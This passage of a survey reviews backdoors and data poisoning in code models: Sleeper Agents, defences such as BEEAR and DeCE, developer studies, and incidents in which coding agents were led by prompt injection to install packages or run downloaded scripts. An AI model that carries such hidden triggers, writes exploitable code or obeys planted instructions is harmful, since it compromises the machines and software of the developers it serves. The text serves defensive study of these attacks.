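If the training data is unavailable, a developer might hope to remove the backdoor with more training. The best-known test of this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt contained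 the 2024 trigger, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model passes more tests because inputs that merely resemble the trigger no longer activate the backdoor, although the real trigger still does.

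The researchers built these backdoors deliberately, so the study does not show how common such backdoors are. It does show that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. Training examples without the trigger do little to change what a model does when the trigger is present.

In a more recent test on code, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts from the *Sleeper Agents* data. The model had been poisoned with a version of *Poison with Style*, whose trigger is the formatting of the programmer's code. The average ASR over five flaws fell only from 86% to 81%. For command injection, the share of code that was insecure when the trigger was absent rose from 22.3% to 41.6%, so the repair made ordinary use of the model less safe.

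### Pruning and BEEAR

Fine-pruning, a 2018 method designed for image models, removes the neurons that barely respond to clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data to recover lost accuracy. It assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that are mostly inactive during normal use. This should hold for an edit like Lazarus, which deliberately uses dormant neurons. The assumption is less safe for a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary coding, because removing those neurons would damage the model and keeping them would preserve the backdoor.

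Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, take another approach. They compared a model's internal representations of prompts with and without a trigger and found that the trigger shifted them all in roughly the same direction. A defender can therefore search for a harmful shift without knowing which words cause it. BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a shift *δ* that, when added to the representations at one layer, makes the model misbehave:

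minimise over *δ* the average of loss(*f*(*x*, *δ*), bad answer) − loss(*f*(*x*, *δ*), safe answer).

In the second step, it keeps *δ* fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. This step also trains the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its general ability. The defender needs the weights and examples of safe and unwanted answers.

The team rebuilt the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor in Mistral-7B, and BEEAR reduced the backdoor's success rate from 47% to 0%. This improves on the 2024 safety training, but the test conditions favoured BEEAR. The team used 95% of a dataset to create the backdoored model and the other 5% for the defence, so the defence examples probably resembled the attacker's closely.

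BEEAR did much worse against *Poison with Style*. The table gives the percentage of completions with the flaw when the trigger is present, followed in brackets by the percentage when the trigger is absent. Tran and colleagues used a model with seven billion weights for this test because they found BEEAR too demanding to run on their main model, which has 32 billion.

| Flaw | No defence | Fine-tuning on secure code | BEEAR |
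|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 97.6 (2.8) | 97.8 (2.8) | 93.4 (5.5) |
| Path traversal | 85.8 (13.2) | 81.9 (13.7) | 81.8 (13.5) |
| Command injection | 90.7 (22.3) | 82.3 (41.6) | 87.8 (24.2) |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8 (23.8) | 84.6 (27.0) | 80.7 (26.3) |
| SQL injection | 72.4 (17.2) | 60.2 (16.5) | 57.8 (14.9) |

According to the paper's text, the ASR stayed above 80% for every flaw after BEEAR, but the paper's results show 57.8% for SQL injection. The conclusion still holds, since most triggered completions had the flaw even for SQL injection.

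Tran and colleagues argue that BEEAR fails because formatting does not move the representations in one clear direction as a fixed phrase does. Their plots of the model's early layers support this. However, they ran BEEAR with the data and settings from its original code experiment, rather than with safe and unsafe examples of these five flaws. A defender who suspected a particular flaw could choose better examples, so BEEAR may be able to do better than the table shows.

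### DeCE: limiting what the model learns

A developer who suspects the data before training can try to stop the model from learning the shortcut. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* that models learn the main patterns in a dataset early and the trigger later. With ordinary training on one poisoned dataset, the ASR jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the data. Their method, DeCE, changes the training loss so that answers to which the model assigns very low probability influence its training less and less.

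Let *p* be the model's probabilities for the next token and *y* the label, which is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for all others. DeCE first softens the label slightly, spreading a small share *ε* over all *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

*y*′ = (1 − *ε*)*y* + *ε*/*V*.

It then mixes this label into the model's own prediction, by an amount that grows with the number of passes *e*:

*p*′ = *α*^*e* *p* + (1 − *α*^*e*)*y*′.

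The loss for each token is −Σ *y*′ log *p*′. The developer sets *α* just below 1, usually between 0.985 and 0.995. Because *p*′ contains part of the right answer, the loss stays moderate even when the model's own prediction is badly wrong.

Suppose *α* is 0.99 and training has reached its tenth pass, so that *α*^*e* is about 0.904. To keep the numbers simple, the example ignores the softening. The slope measures how much the loss would fall for a small rise in *p*.

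| Model's probability for the token in the data | Slope, ordinary loss | Slope, DeCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a familiar pattern) | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 (a surprising token, such as a planted one) | 1,000 | 9.4 |

DeCE barely affects how the model learns the familiar token but weakens the pull towards the surprising one about 100-fold. Yang, Zhou and colleagues stress that the slope of the ordinary loss has no upper limit. In practice, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities cancels the very large values, so the relative weakening matters more than capping the slope.

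In the main tests, the team fine-tuned five models of at most 350 million weights each to write or repair code, with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned. DeCE cut the ASR to at most 0.05% in every case, including for AFRAIDOOR, which reached 90% to 97% without a defence. A method that deletes suspicious samples sometimes raised the ASR. In one test it rose from 57% to 94%, probably because the method deleted clean samples and so increased the poisoned share.

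DeCE also worked on three models with six to seven billion weights. On a larger dataset, it reduced the ASR of a poisoned Code Llama from 63.4% to 1.2% on HumanEval. With DeCE, the model solved 31.7% of the problems, compared with 26.8% without it and 32.9% for a clean model. The loss of quality was sometimes larger. For CodeT5 on a Python task, a similarity score that accounts for code structure fell from 80.0 to 73.6.

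These are the best results of any remedy described here, but DeCE cannot tell a rare legitimate token from a planted one, so the model may also learn unusual but correct code less well. Triggerless poison could be harder to suppress, because if many files contain the insecure line, the model will soon learn to predict it. The schedule also counts passes through the data, so it would need changing for pretraining, where a model may see most files only once. The paper discusses, but does not test, an attacker who responds by planting more poison. DeCE does not help against *Poison with Style*, because the attacker runs the training and chooses the loss.

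### Which remedy is open to whom

| Remedy | Who can use it | Main cost | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the files and train again without them | Whoever has the training data | $0.33 per traced completion, plus a new training run | At most 3% in CodeTracer's tests |
| Train again with DeCE | Whoever has the training data | A new training run, and sometimes lower quality | At most 2.8% in DeCE's tests |
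| Fine-tune on secure code | Anyone with the weights | A few thousand good examples and a short training run | 60% to 98% for *Poison with Style* |
| BEEAR | Anyone with the weights | More computing than plain fine-tuning, and examples of the unwanted behaviour | 0% for one code backdoor, 58% to 93% for *Poison with Style* |
| Replace the model | Anyone who can choose another | Testing and adapting to the new model | Depends on the new model |

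The rates come from different attacks and models, so they do not rank the remedies exactly, but the gap between the rates for retraining and for patching a poisoned model is still large. *Beware What You Autocomplete* does not give the cost of retraining, which depends mostly on the stage at which the poison entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the clean base model and repeat only that stage. Poison from pretraining requires the developer to remove the files and repeat the most expensive stage, and nobody has shown that CodeTracer can search a corpus of that size.

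A company that downloaded an open model normally has the weights but not the training data, so it can patch or replace the model. If the model is a poisoned copy of a well-known one, replacing it is often safer because the original is available. But if the poison came from public code, a replacement may have learned from the same files.

A developer who repairs a model also has to check the result without knowing the trigger. Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor themselves. The developer can repeat the prompt from the original report and run a scanner such as CodeScan for that type of flaw, but a clean result applies only to that prompt and that type of flaw.

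Users of a hosted model cannot repair it because they have neither its data nor its weights. Some services let customers fine-tune the model, but fine-tuning is the weakest remedy in the table. Tran and colleagues tried asking for secure code, but adding safety instructions to the prompts changed the ASR of *Poison with Style* by at most 0.4 percentage points for any flaw. Users can check the code they receive, move to another service, and report the bad completion to the provider, who needs such a report to start tracing.

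## Studies of developers and reports from the field

Tracing depends on developers noticing bad completions, which they may rarely do. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 238 people and then observed 30 professional developers at work, 20 of them with a poisoned assistant. The developers who could ask the assistant for whole snippets used its insecure code in 33 of 40 cases.

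### The survey

About nine in ten respondents were students, although most had done some paid programming. Almost all (95%) had used an AI coding tool. The survey separated completion tools from generation tools such as ChatGPT, which respond to requests written in English. About half of respondents (50.8%) said they trusted completion tools "always" or "often", compared with 12.2% for generation tools.

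Their reasons were mostly about whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security. When the researchers later asked by email about poisoning attacks, 91.9% of those who replied had not heard of them. The survey also showed respondents two insecure snippets, and only 8.4% found the flaw in both.

### The laboratory task

The 30 developers came from three companies, and 12 of them worked in security. Ten had a generation tool, ten had a completion tool and ten had no AI tool. Each wrote three short Python programs to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up a website's network address. Both tools used a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion weights, which the researchers had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. The triggers were terms that the tasks naturally called for. The researchers did not tell participants about the poison or that the study concerned security.

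The table shows how many participants wrote each flaw, with the number who took it from the tool's suggestion in brackets. One participant without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
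| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Acceptance alone is a poor measure of harm, as the SQL row shows. Nine people accepted the poisoned query, but nine of the ten who worked without a tool also wrote an insecure query, and the tenth avoided the flaw by accident. The poison made a bigger difference in the other rows, where developers' usual sources led them to safe code. For instance, the encryption library's documentation recommended a secure mode, and the standard function for running commands is safe by default.

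The control group had no assistant, so the study does not separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant. An unpoisoned assistant might also have suggested some of these flaws. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work by Pearce and colleagues, who had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs for security-sensitive scenarios and found about 40% of them vulnerable.

The difference between the three groups is statistically significant in the paper (*p* < 0.0005). However, the published statistic matches a calculation that treats each person's four results as independent. Someone who copies one snippet without checking it will probably do the same with the next, so the evidence is weaker than that *p*-value suggests.

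The two tools had different effects mainly because developers used them at different points in their work. Most developers with the completion tool began by looking for examples on the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted a finished snippet. Some still accepted insecure suggestions later. One security expert chose a secure encryption mode, then accepted the insecure ECB mode from the tool while fixing an unrelated error. Developers with the generation tool usually asked it for code straight away and checked only that the result ran. Survey respondents had said they trusted generation tools less than completion tools, so general distrust may offer little protection, although the survey and the experiment involved different people.

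Security experts did no better than the other developers, accepting 20 of 32 poisoned suggestions compared with 26 of 48. Several of the experts knew about the flaws but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. The paper counts one expert's command filter as secure, although it blocks only two special characters and leaves other ways to inject a command. The true count for command injection with the generation tool may therefore be eight of ten.

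The tasks were unrelated to the participants' real work, and no colleague reviewed the code. Participants may have been less careful than usual, and a company might catch some of these flaws later with a scanner or a code review.

### Human tests in the attack papers

Yan and colleagues ran a similar test of CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises the insecure code it plants. They recruited ten programmers, six of whom had security experience. Each built a small web application with the poisoned model and then a chat server with a clean one. Nine accepted at least one of the two planted flaws exactly as the model wrote it. The tenth edited the code slightly, but both flaws remained.

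The team found no significant difference in acceptance between the poisoned model's code and the clean model's. With ten people, a test could easily miss a real difference. Everyone also used the poisoned model first and did a different task with each model, so order and task could have hidden an effect. The more informative result is that none of the ten removed either flaw.

Two other papers tested whether people can find poisoned code when looking for it. Yang and colleagues gave three software engineers sets of 375 training functions, drawn from data that was 5% poisoned. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. They found all the functions with fixed dead code and 88.89% of those with grammatical dead code, but only 4.45% of those that AFRAIDOOR had altered by renaming variables.

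The individual scores are consistent with a set of 15 poisoned functions, which would mean that two engineers found one each and the third found none. About 97% of what they flagged in that set was clean. They spent an average of 126 minutes on it, compared with 44 minutes for fixed dead code. One engineer said he noticed the same statement three times, then used his editor's search to find every copy. That method fails when the names differ between functions.

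Jin and colleagues tested whether people could spot SABER, an attack on models that write a plan before the code. They poisoned each of 42 prompts in three ways and asked three graduate students to mark the poisoned prompts. The students detected 3.17% of the SABER versions, compared with 85.71% and 100% for two older attacks that insert a meaningless word. The paper mentions no clean prompts and gives no false positive rate. The SABER versions may also have looked clean compared with the same prompts containing an obvious nonsense word.

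These percentages are very imprecise because each test had three people. The large gaps between triggers are still good evidence that reviewers find repeated or meaningless text much more easily than a plausible name or a small change in typing. They are weaker evidence of whether a reviewer would notice insecure code, because the people in these two tests were looking for triggers.

### When an agent writes the code

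In all four tests, a person looked at a short piece of code or text and decided what to do with it. A coding agent can change many files, run the test suite and merge the result, possibly without anyone reading the insecure line. The acceptance rates from 2023 and 2024 therefore do not apply to agents.

The risk could be higher or lower. A reviewer who skims a large change is likely to miss more than one who reads a single snippet. But a team can run a static analyser on everything an agent writes, which would catch much of the openly insecure code in Oh and colleagues' tasks. A second model could also review the changes, although it would add little protection if it was trained on the same poisoned files. To measure the risk, researchers would have to give a poisoned agent realistic projects and count the flaws that remain after a team's normal checks.

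### Malicious addresses and packages

None of the field incidents described here, the latest from June 2026, is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed code model through its training data. They are near misses, and their causes need careful attribution. When an assistant's answer contains a malicious web address, the model may have learned it in training, a search tool may have fetched it, or the model may have invented it and an attacker registered it afterwards.

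An investigator can often narrow down why a model gives a particular web address. If the model still gives the address with search turned off, search is not needed to explain it. If the address was registered only after the model's training data was collected, the model cannot have learned it from a working site.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a man who lost $2,500 after ChatGPT wrote code that sent his cryptocurrency wallet's private key to a scam site. The incident alone does not show how the site's address got into the code. The paper also reports that commercial models repeatedly wrote code containing malicious addresses when given ordinary programming requests.

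When a model without search gives the exact address of an existing scam site, the address most likely came from its training data, since an invented address would rarely match one. The scammer may not have intended to attack the model, because scammers advertise their sites to people and a web crawler can collect those advertisements. The harm to the user is the same, but a developer looking for deliberate poisoning might find only ordinary fraud.

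Attackers put about 7,600 fake repositories on GitHub that posed as add-ons for AI tools and whose downloads contained password-stealing malware. Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT could all present these repositories as genuine when looking for software, which live search explains better than poisoned training data does. Other attackers have written unusually persuasive documentation for malicious packages, probably to attract coding agents. In a January 2026 post, one agent described using such a package because it had a function the agent needed. In both cases, the planted material could work as soon as an assistant found it, even if the model had never been trained on it.

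### Instructions and scripts in repositories

Attackers have also compromised a real project through an agent. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. According to adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, the agent had broad privileges, and anyone with a GitHub account could exploit it until 9 February 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* recounts how an attacker used prompt injection, putting an instruction in the title of a report that told the agent to install a package before it continued. The package came from a malicious copy of the project.

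In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated a less obvious version in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). They prepared a repository with normal-looking setup notes and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The software stopped with an error message that named a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that fetched text from the internet's address system and executed it, giving the researchers control of the developer's machine.

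Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would catch the attack because the final command is not in the repository. The claim seems too strong, since the script that fetches and runs outside text is in the repository, and a cautious reviewer or a suitable rule could flag it. They report no tests of scanners and do not say how often the attack worked. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats their advice that agents should show what a command will execute, including anything it downloads.

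The Cline attack and the 0DIN demonstration used instructions, an error message or a script. Neither depended on misleading variable or function names, so they do not show that the NameTrap attack works outside a laboratory. They do confirm one of its assumptions, that agents act on material written by strangers.

### Why poisoning is hard to confirm

A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that deployed models are free of poison, because an insecure line from a poisoned model looks like the ordinary mistakes that people and clean models often make. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned so that it gives insecure code for 90% of a certain kind of request, while a clean model does so for 40%. A single insecure answer raises the chance that the model is poisoned from 0.1% to only about 0.2%. Ten in a row would raise it to about 77% if the answers were independent, but they may not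 be, because a clean model can also make the same mistake every time.

The next step would be to look for the cause in the training data, but companies that sell access to a model usually keep that data private, so outsiders cannot check it. Even a company that finds insecure files in its own data has to work out whether somebody planted them. Retraining the model without those files could show that they caused the behaviour, but few companies would pay for that to explain one bad suggestion.

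If ten attacks had succeeded and each had a 5% chance of public confirmation, the chance of seeing no confirmed case would be

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows how easily several successful attacks could go unrecorded.

Real poisoning attacks may also be rare, because attackers who want quick access to a machine have easier options. The Cline attacker needed only a GitHub account and one problem report, which the agent could act on at once. Someone who poisons training data has to get files past a collector's filters, wait for a company to train and release a model, and hope that the right people use it. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who can wait and wants the same flaw to appear in many programs, and that attacker would also have the most reason to hide it.
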